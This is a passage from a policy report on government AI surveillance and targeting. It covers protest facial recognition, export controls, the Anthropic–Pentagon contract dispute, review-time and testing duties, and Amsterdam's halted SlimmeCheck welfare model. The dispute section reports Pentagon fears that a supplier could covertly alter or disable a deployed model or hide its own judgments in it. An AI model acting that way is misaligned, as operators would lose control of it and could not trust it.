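| Britain | Not live under the Met's policy, which limits matches to a watchlist | A senior police officer, for live cameras | Signs announce live cameras, but not who is on the list |
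| Russia | Yes, in practice | Nobody outside the security agencies | Often only when police stop them |
| China | Yes, if police consider it necessary for public security | No judge | Signs announce cameras, but police can keep identifications secret |
| United States | Not in Washington State; many states have no specific ban | Depends on the state | Usually not, unless prosecutors charge them |

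In the EU, no judge could approve live identification of the whole march, because attending it is not a crime and naming everyone is not a search for a particular person. To identify marchers from recordings, police would have to rely on an older EU directive, which allows them to process biometric data only when "strictly necessary". Identifying 5,000 people whom nobody suspects of anything would be hard to justify under that test, but a marcher might have to go to court to prove that it was unlawful.

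A government can also outlaw a protest, then use facial recognition on the people who attend. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban the Budapest Pride march and use facial recognition to identify attendees. Tens of thousands of people still marched. Civil-rights groups argued that the system worked quickly enough to count as real-time identification, which the AI Act would forbid for such a minor offense. If the system only searched recordings, the act's limits on untargeted searches did not yet apply.

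British police have used live facial recognition at a protest. In September 2025, about 150,000 people attended a London rally organized by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson, and 26 officers were injured. The head of the Metropolitan Police, Mark Rowley, said afterward that the police had no "intelligence basis" for using the cameras and that scanning faces at protests could have "a chilling effect", according to the BBC's *No 'basis' for face scanning at rally, Met says*.

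Statewatch's *England* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Met used the cameras in an area that people were likely to pass through on their way to Robinson's next march. This time the police cited intelligence to justify it. The biometrics commissioner warned that misidentifications and violations of fundamental rights could lead to lawsuits, according to Biometric Update's *UK watchdog warns of legal risks as London police deploy LFR*.

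The Met's policy requires the authorizing officer to consider whether cameras would discourage people from protesting, and to refuse if a less intrusive method would work. The High Court gave weight to this requirement. But the officer works for the force that wants to use the cameras, and no judge or outside regulator has to approve the decision. Statewatch adds that police routinely film demonstrations and may later run the footage through facial-recognition software, which the Met's policy on live cameras does not cover.

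A marcher can ask the Met for her data to find out whether she was on a watchlist. The force can refuse if an answer would harm an investigation, and it may no longer have the record because it must delete each watchlist within 24 hours. The European Court of Human Rights has limited what police can keep about protesters. In 2019 it ruled that Britain had violated the privacy of John Catt, a peaceful campaigner in his nineties, by holding records of his attendance at demonstrations in an "extremism" database.

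In Russia and China, the example is partly hypothetical because the authorities rarely permit opposition marches. A person who joins an unauthorized march breaks the law, which gives the police a reason to identify her.

American marchers outside states such as Washington would have to rely mainly on the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly, and a lawsuit would be difficult. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a case about the Army's monitoring of lawful political activity because the plaintiffs said the surveillance discouraged them but showed no more specific harm. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, except those relevant to authorized law-enforcement activity. An agency would probably claim that exception for records of a protest.

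The police could also identify marchers without cameras, by buying location data, finding the phones that were at the march, and checking where each phone was overnight. A marcher would be even less likely to discover this than a face scan, since agencies don't post signs in the street when they buy data.

### Do security agencies need exemptions?

Governments have a good argument for some secrecy. If police had to tell a suspected bomber that he was on a watchlist, he could avoid the cameras or flee. Police may also need to act before a judge has read their application, because a kidnapper could leave the station in the meantime. EU governments also insist that national security is each country's own responsibility, as the EU's founding treaty states.

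European courts have accepted parts of this argument but still require safeguards when national security is at stake. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled on laws that made phone and internet companies keep data for intelligence agencies or hand it over to them. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply. The court held that EU law does apply when a government imposes duties on companies, even if the government cites national security. That reasoning does not cover an intelligence agency that films a march with its own cameras.

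The European Convention on Human Rights still applies to such an agency, since every EU country and Britain belong to it. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may need to intercept communications in bulk, but found that Britain's mass interception had violated privacy rights, partly because a minister approved it instead of someone independent of the government. Independent approval answers the argument for secrecy fairly well, because a judge can examine a secret watchlist without telling the people on it. The law can also allow for emergencies without giving up review, as the EU's 24-hour rule does.

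In the case of Nikolai Glukhin, whom police tracked through Moscow's metro, the same court criticized Russian law for setting no limits on when police could use facial recognition or whom they could target. It also concluded that using such an intrusive method against a peaceful protester was not necessary in a democratic society.

Court rulings that interpret the law can also be secret, and citizens then cannot tell whether the exemptions those rulings define are narrow. Crow's Nest reports that in October 2026 two US senators demanded that the government declassify a ruling by the court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance.

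Britain's government relies more on results. The Home Office reports that a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026 led to 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnapping, and that crime in the area fell 10.5 percent from the previous year. The arrests are a real benefit, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence because the Home Office gives no figure for similar areas without cameras. Neither result shows that police need to scan people at protests.

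### Why export controls miss so much

An export control requires a company to get a government license before selling certain goods abroad. Most controls on surveillance technology come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member countries agree on lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The lists include equipment for intercepting mobile phones, tools used with spyware, and systems that monitor internet traffic, but they generally do not cover facial-recognition cameras. The members, which include Russia but not China, add items by consensus.

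The EU has a broader rule. Under a 2021 regulation, a member government can require a license to export unlisted surveillance technology if it may contribute to repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns of such a risk through its own checks must report it. But the rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance that collect or analyze data from information and telecommunications systems. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, ordinary cameras in public places fall outside this definition. Facial-recognition software that analyzes stored video might qualify, but the exporter would still have to check whether it was designed for covert use. A government that openly tells people they are being filmed may therefore find it easier to import cameras.

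The United States focuses more on who buys its technology. In 2019 it put Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist because of their role in repression in Xinjiang. American firms need a license to supply these companies and usually cannot get one, but the listing does not forbid the companies to sell finished cameras to other governments. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed controls on facial-recognition systems designed for scanning crowds, but it had not adopted them by the time the administration changed in January 2025.

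Components are even harder to control, because the chips used for facial recognition also run video games and hospital scanners. Reuters reported in 2023 that companies behind Moscow's facial-recognition system had used chips from Nvidia and Intel. A seller may believe that a shipment is for an office network, and a distributor in another country can resell it. Even if a Western ban were perfectly enforced, buyers could turn to Chinese suppliers.

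The AI Act does not close these gaps, because it regulates AI sold or used within the EU. In 2015 the French company Morpho won a contract to supply facial-recognition equipment to Shanghai's police. A European company making a similar sale today might need an export license, but the AI Act's ban on live identification would not stop it from selling foreign police a system that identifies everyone at a march.

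## Can companies limit how governments use their AI?

A company that sells AI to a government can forbid certain uses in its contract, even if no law forbids them. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and in March 2026 the Pentagon formally labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California ruled that label unlawful in August. But the Pentagon had issued a second label under a different law, which an appeals court in Washington upheld in September. The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude.

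### From contract terms to a blacklist

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits did not seem to worry the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

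That fall, in talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He objected to mass surveillance because AI was changing what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

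On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

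Amodei refused on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as writing advertisements.

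The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and wrote that the company had demanded an approval role in operations. He later said that, in a December meeting, Anthropic had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had a reasonable complaint, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval. But on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally approved the label, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

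The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who could rule out such uses than about a planned operation.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. The officials' statements were important evidence. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance".

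Lin also found that the government violated the Fifth Amendment by shutting Anthropic out of federal work without notice or a chance to respond. A hearing might have corrected the government's mistaken claim that Anthropic could access, change or switch off Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The government eventually stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

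The label also went beyond the statute Hegseth had cited, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Lin read this to mean covert acts, which do not include a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms. Officials also skipped required steps. They never explained to Congress why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

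Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. But she held that the company was entitled to have the label and Hegseth's ban struck down, and to an injunction stopping agencies from carrying out Trump's order.

Lin's ruling protects a company from punishment for criticizing the government, but it does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept the company's limits. Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that the court left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. An administration might therefore try to justify a penalty by citing only a company's terms and not its interviews, although it would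 still need a law that allowed the penalty.

### The second label

Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that the Pentagon had labeled it under two statutes, so the company had to sue twice. The second case concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the label under that law while it considered the case. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

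On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the supply-risk label on Claude by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. At an earlier hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

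Unpredictability is a weak reason for excluding only Anthropic. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only the Pentagon's distrust of the company set Anthropic apart. The wording of the statutes may partly explain why the courts disagreed, since the 2018 law covers sabotage by "any person" and does not require an adversary. But the appeals court also found no constitutional violation, which is harder to reconcile with Lin's ruling.

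| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27: label unlawful | September 25: label upheld, 2–1 |
| What the law covers | Sabotage by an "adversary" | Sabotage by "any person" |
| Practical effect | Agencies may not carry out Trump's order, and contractors may do business with Anthropic | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it |

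According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal of Lin's earlier injunction had been on hold until the Washington court ruled.

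The label may affect more than Pentagon work. Lawyers have advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude in one office and does military work in another may find it simpler to drop Claude than to prove that it never uses Claude for the military work.

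### What did other suppliers accept?

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's ban. It said publicly that it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and it added a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract language OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes".

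Under the weapons clause, OpenAI's models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This may rule out very little, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target. After public criticism, OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause within days, announcing an addition that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers.

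OpenAI also said that it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep employees with security clearances involved. If these measures work as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but OpenAI was a rival that had just made a deal with the customer Anthropic was losing.

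In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its published principles in February 2025. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies for "lawful operational use" of AI on its classified networks. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these companies obtained limits that Anthropic could have accepted.

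### Contracts as a form of regulation

A supplier can act long before a legislature does. In June 2020 Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police until a national law governed it, and Congress still has not passed one. A contract can also cover matters that legislation usually separates, as Anthropic's terms did with weapons and surveillance. Those terms also applied to classified military work, which the EU's AI Act exempts.

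A company's limits protect only the people it chooses to protect. Anthropic's surveillance limit covered Americans, not foreigners. Its weapons limit covered only autonomous weapons, so it did not keep Claude out of Maven, a decision-support system in which officers approve the targets. Yet the best-documented wrongful deaths involve decision-support systems.

Contract limits are also private agreements. Amodei and Michael exchanged drafts by email, and the public can read them only because the dispute went to court. The parties can remove a clause quickly and without public notice, whereas a legislature generally has to repeal a law in public. Someone the military tracked in breach of Anthropic's terms would probably have no right to sue, because they did not sign the contract.

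She and Anthropic would probably never find out. Lin's ruling describes the company's limits as purely contractual, because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the limits by technical means. A version of Claude for national-security customers scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Microsoft faced a similar problem with Israel's Unit 8200. Its terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, but in August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's services the next month. So the terms had an effect, but only after journalists had found the violation, and the unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon.

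A supplier with live access to the model its military customers were using could catch a forbidden use, but the Pentagon would have much better grounds for calling the supplier a security risk. Lin rejected the sabotage theory partly because Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. A supplier could avoid the need for access by training the model to refuse forbidden uses. However, the Pentagon told the court it feared that Anthropic might secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a model, so a supplier would at least have to disclose what it had trained the model to refuse.

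A government can get around a contract limit most easily by changing supplier, since it needs only one company to agree. If five companies could each do a job and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is about 33 percent (0.8^5). This assumes that the companies decide independently. In practice, what happened to Anthropic may make other companies less willing to refuse, while employee protests may make them more willing.

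Governments need time to change AI suppliers. Hegseth allowed up to six months to replace Claude, and Michael was still seeking a deal with Anthropic after calling it a threat. A company with a clearly better product therefore has some bargaining power until its rivals catch up.

### Who should decide?

Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters cannot remove Amodei the way they can remove a president. People who admire Anthropic's refusal might dislike the next one. Elon Musk also decided what a military could do with his product when, in 2022, he declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are also vague, and a company that interprets them during a war has real power over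 how the war is fought.

But a practice can be lawful without voters ever having debated it, as with government purchases of Americans' location data. Using a language model to search such records for millions of people would greatly change what the government knows about its citizens, but it might not require a vote. What counts as lawful can also change after the parties sign a contract. The Pentagon can rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons, so an "all lawful uses" clause lets it loosen its own limits.

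The democratic objection is strongest when a company decides case by case, as Musk did and as Anthropic would have done if the Pentagon had been required to ask it for permission. The objection is much weaker when both sides know a fixed limit in advance, because the government can plan around it, buy from another company or ask Congress for a law. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it found Anthropic's terms unacceptable.

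## Which national rules would the evidence support?

The evidence supports four duties for governments: give people time to check targets, test systems where they will be used, keep databases separate, and keep logs that outsiders can check. The evidence shows more clearly what goes wrong than what would fix it, so numbers such as the 30 minutes in the table are starting points that a government should adjust after trying them.

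| Finding | Strength of the evidence | Exact duty | Who enforces it | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People approve targets hastily | Good that people accept bad advice, mixed on whether time helps | Review each planned target for 30 minutes, with at most 16 per analyst per shift | Inspectors outside the chain of command | Leave files open unread, or call every target urgent |
| Agencies do not define or measure errors | Strong | Test in the conditions of use, publish what counts as an error, and set a failing score beforehand | A testing office that the system's managers do not control | Test in easy conditions, or pick a flattering definition |
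| Agencies repurpose data | Strong that it happens, weak on which limits work | Join databases only if a statute names them and the purpose, and delete records on a fixed date | A data-protection regulator and the courts | Buy the data, or get it from private owners |
| Audits miss abuse | Strong for Flock, thinner elsewhere | Log every search with a case number, and store a copy outside the agency | An auditor who can suspend users | Enter a real case number for an unrelated search |

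### How long should a person look at a target?

An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name, as one did with Lavender, cannot check much. It is less clear how much time is enough. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with advice from an AI system. They had a time limit for half of the images. The advice improved the estimates overall, but about 7 percent of the time an expert gave up a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger. Earlier studies found mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines.

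In another experiment, *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more good advice. An army should usually accept that trade, because rejecting a good nomination loses a target, while accepting a bad one can kill a family. Participants with more at stake also took longer, but they tended to defer more to wrong advice, although that difference was not statistically significant.

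No experiment supports exactly 30 minutes. A government could find a better number by measuring how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. An army could add known mistakes to the queue, such as a schoolteacher's file, and lock these files so that no one can attack the people in them. If reviewers catch nine in ten after 30 minutes but only five in ten after five minutes, the longer review is probably worth the extra time. The planted files would also expose an analyst who opens a file and waits for the timer to run out.

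Inspectors can easily check compliance with a minimum review time, because it implies a minimum number of staff. Suppose a headquarters receives 100 target nominations a day and must spend at least 30 minutes reviewing each. That takes 50 staff hours, or seven analysts on eight-hour shifts. Two analysts would have time for only 32 nominations, so if they approve all 100, they have spent an average of less than ten minutes on each. An inspector can discover this from the duty roster and the number of nominations, without seeing the targets.

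Wars can produce far more nominations than that. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day.

| Targets to review in a day | Staff hours | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 7 |
| 1,000, about as many as US forces struck on the first day of the war in Iran | 500 | 63 |
| 3,000, the European general's goal | 1,500 | 188 |

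Even 188 analysts are less than a tenth of the staff behind the Iraq-era targeting cell that CSIS compares with Maven's 20 people, so the rule would cancel only part of the labor that AI saves. But it would be incompatible with some ambitions. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a goal of helping a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour" with Maven. Not all of those decisions would be strikes, but if they were, 20 people splitting them evenly would have 72 seconds for each.

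Some targets cannot wait half an hour. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill distinguish deliberate targets, which planners often find days or weeks ahead, from dynamic ones, which come up during operations. Either kind can be time-sensitive. A rule could require the full review for deliberate targets and allow a shorter check for a missile launcher that is about to move, if an officer records why it could not wait and someone reviews the case afterward. If the share of targets labeled urgent jumped from 10 to 90 percent after the rule took effect, inspectors would have reason to check whether officers were misusing the label.

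*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US advocacy group ARI, proposes a much shorter minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the strike. Commanders could waive the delay, and systems that intercept incoming rockets would be exempt. The number comes largely from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars, who need about three seconds to begin to understand the situation and gain little after seven. Five seconds may be enough to notice that a radar is tracking a friendly aircraft, but it is not enough to find out whether a man on a list is a militant. The Lavender officer's 20 seconds would have satisfied the rule. A five-second delay makes sense as a last look before firing, after someone has properly checked the target.

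### Which errors should a test count?

The law of war already requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, interprets a precaution as feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. To weigh the two, an army must first measure how often its software wrongly marks civilians as targets. If 20% of the names on a list of 1,000 are wrong, halving the error rate takes 100 civilians off the list, but if 1% are wrong, it takes off only five. An army that has never measured its errors has no basis for claiming that a better check is not feasible.

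Testers have to measure a system's performance where troops will use it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may perform worse in the tropics. They also note that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a new review after a "substantial" update but never defines "substantial". A stricter rule could count any retraining of the model as substantial.

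Tests should also cover the human controls. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), the Pentagon's procedure for buying software has no fixed way to verify, before a program enters its execution phase, that people can meaningfully oversee a targeting system. A rule could close this gap by requiring a named official to watch an ordinary operator stop the system, and to sign a statement that the stop worked.

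Agencies also have to define in advance what counts as an error. A welfare office provides the best example of why this matters.

### How Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck and stopped it

Caseworkers in Amsterdam decide which welfare applications look suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can then demand bank records or visit people at home, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began to design SlimmeCheck, or "Smart Check", to take over the first screening and send fewer people to the investigators, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials had reason to be careful because the Dutch state had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child-care benefit fraud in an earlier scandal involving an algorithm. The national government resigned over that scandal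 in 2021.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not their gender, nationality or age. Its designers chose a type of model that lets people inspect how it reaches its results.

The city's data-protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council's criticism led the city to drop some of the variables, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to drop the whole experiment. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

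The city continued, beginning with a test that had no consequences for applicants. It ran the model on recent applications, and experts re-investigated those it flagged. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than citizens, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens.

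The data scientists then changed the weight of each past case in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved an investigation and more to Western applicants who had. For applicants who had not deserved one, they did the reverse. Most of the gap between nationalities disappeared.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and employees checked the ones it flagged. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than other applicants. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Some officials wanted another year to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the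 pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

An agency could have passed some of these tests by choosing another definition of bias. The figures below are for the original model.

| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |

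The model was biased against foreigners by the first measure and against Dutch citizens by the second. Both results are correct, because the model flagged a much larger share of the foreigners. Amsterdam chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A law that only required agencies to be "unbiased" would let them run both tests and publish the one they passed.

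The city also never checked whether the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and Lighthouse Reports found that it was. Stopping the pilot was only a partial success, because the work went back to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased.

Amsterdam also listed the model's purpose, data and human checks in a public register. But *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's entry for SlimmeCheck, still states that the model can pick out applications better than staff can, a claim the pilot disproved. A duty to publish should therefore cover test results as well as descriptions.

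### Why is this rare when tests are secret?

Groot Wassink later said that he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that critics would have been right to attack him. He could expect that criticism because the pilot was public. When the results are secret, an official takes little political risk by keeping a bad system, but stopping it means admitting to colleagues that the money was wasted, and the official may be blamed if an attack follows.

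Errors in secret systems are also harder to discover. A welfare applicant usually knows that she is under investigation and can object, but a man on a target list does not know he is on it, and a bomb may destroy the evidence that he was a civilian.

Besides secrecy, another obstacle is that some agencies have not checked their models for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias. Amsterdam handed over its records at once, while in other investigations the journalists waited months or years, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

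SlimmeCheck was the only one of the six systems Sania and colleagues compared that officials formally shut down, but this does not prove that openness was the reason. It was also small, still in a pilot and built by the city itself, which made it easy to abandon. Armies may drop bad systems without telling anyone. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, but nobody has confirmed this, so if it was dropped, other armies cannot learn why.

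Courts can also stop a system if people know enough about it to sue. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, another Dutch welfare system, because it violated the right to private life, as OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* recounts.

### Inspectors who can see secrets

An army has good reasons to hide its software's weaknesses. An enemy who learned that a model could not recognize trucks under wet netting would use it to hide trucks. But an enemy gains little from knowing how the army defines an error, when it last tested the model, or whether the model passed. A ministry can publish those facts and keep the specific weaknesses classified.

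Someone outside the program still has to check that its reports are true. Inspectors who hold security clearances and do not answer to the commanders they inspect could do this. Britain has a similar arrangement for surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, can examine the intelligence agencies' secret files and publishes a yearly report that includes their errors. An inspector of military AI would need the same access to rosters, logs and test results, and the power to suspend a system.

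Inspectors also need protection from the government. In January 2025 President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. A fixed term and appointment by the legislature would help, but only if the government obeys the law.

Outsiders without clearances can help with testing too. European data-protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists its applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned only the totals. University researchers could write tests for a targeting model in the same way, and the army could run them on classified data. But the agency running the tests could invent the results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own figures. Having a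 cleared inspector watch the tests would make cheating harder.

Police searches need a different kind of check. Flock's software could reject any search without a valid case number, rather than accept a vague reason, and send a copy of each log entry to an auditor whom the police do not control. The auditor would compare a sample of searches with the case files to catch officers who use a number from another case.

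If 1 percent of searches are improper, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300). If only one in 10,000 is improper, the chance falls to 3 percent. Protest-related searches may be about that rare, so auditors should also select suspicious searches for review, such as those for cars parked near a demonstration.

### Incident reports that someone has to answer

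An analyst had already logged the changes to the site of the school in Minab, so a duty to report would not have saved the school. The military also needed a duty to respond to such reports. For example, any report that a target's record may be wrong could lock that record until a named officer resolves the doubt.

People will report their own mistakes only if reporting is safe. US aviation has handled this well since 1976. Pilots and controllers send reports of dangerous events to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. Those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A military version could protect operators who report a near miss without protecting those who hide one or deliberately attack civilians.

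The incident repository in the Senate's defense bill would let the Pentagon track its own failures. Cleared inspectors should be able to read it, and the public should at least learn how many incidents it contains. A low number could mean that the systems are safe or that incidents aren't being reported. If a unit used a targeting system every day for a year and reported nothing, an inspector should check its logs for unreported incidents.

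### Keeping databases apart

Moscow's Sfera draws on passport and public-service records, and the platform in Xinjiang connects to databases of second-hand cars. To restrict such links, Sania and colleagues recommend strict rules on sharing data between agencies, with explicit limits on how long agencies may keep it.

A statute would have to name each database that police may link and the purpose for linking it. A phrase such as "public safety" would be too broad. Records of people who are not under suspicion might expire after three days. If cameras record a million license plates a day, police would then hold three million records instead of 30 million under a 30-day limit, and they could not use them to trace someone who attended a rally three weeks ago. They would also lose evidence of some crimes that come to light later. A judge could order them to preserve records from a particular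 place and time, but only if police asked within the three days.

Governments clearly repurpose data, but nobody seems to have measured how much limits on doing so reduce abuse. Agencies could get around such limits by buying records from a broker or requesting them from a homeowners' association. The limits should therefore apply to any data the police obtain, whoever collected it. Sania and colleagues also want governments to regulate the private companies that build and run scattered networks such as Flock's.

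They also advise lawmakers to require more transparency, define misuse and its consequences in law, and set "red lines" for performance before a pilot begins. Red lines make it easier for officials to abandon a system without embarrassment, as in Amsterdam, where they could point to figures showing that the model did worse than the old process. This is sensible, though it rests on one case.

They advise developers to assume that a government will repurpose their system, and to build safeguards into the software instead of relying on users to follow procedures. Developers should also watch for data that reveal ethnicity or religion, even indirectly. These measures could prevent careless abuse in Amsterdam or Illinois, but they would do little in Xinjiang, where officials want software that singles out Uyghurs.

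### Which military systems should the rules cover?

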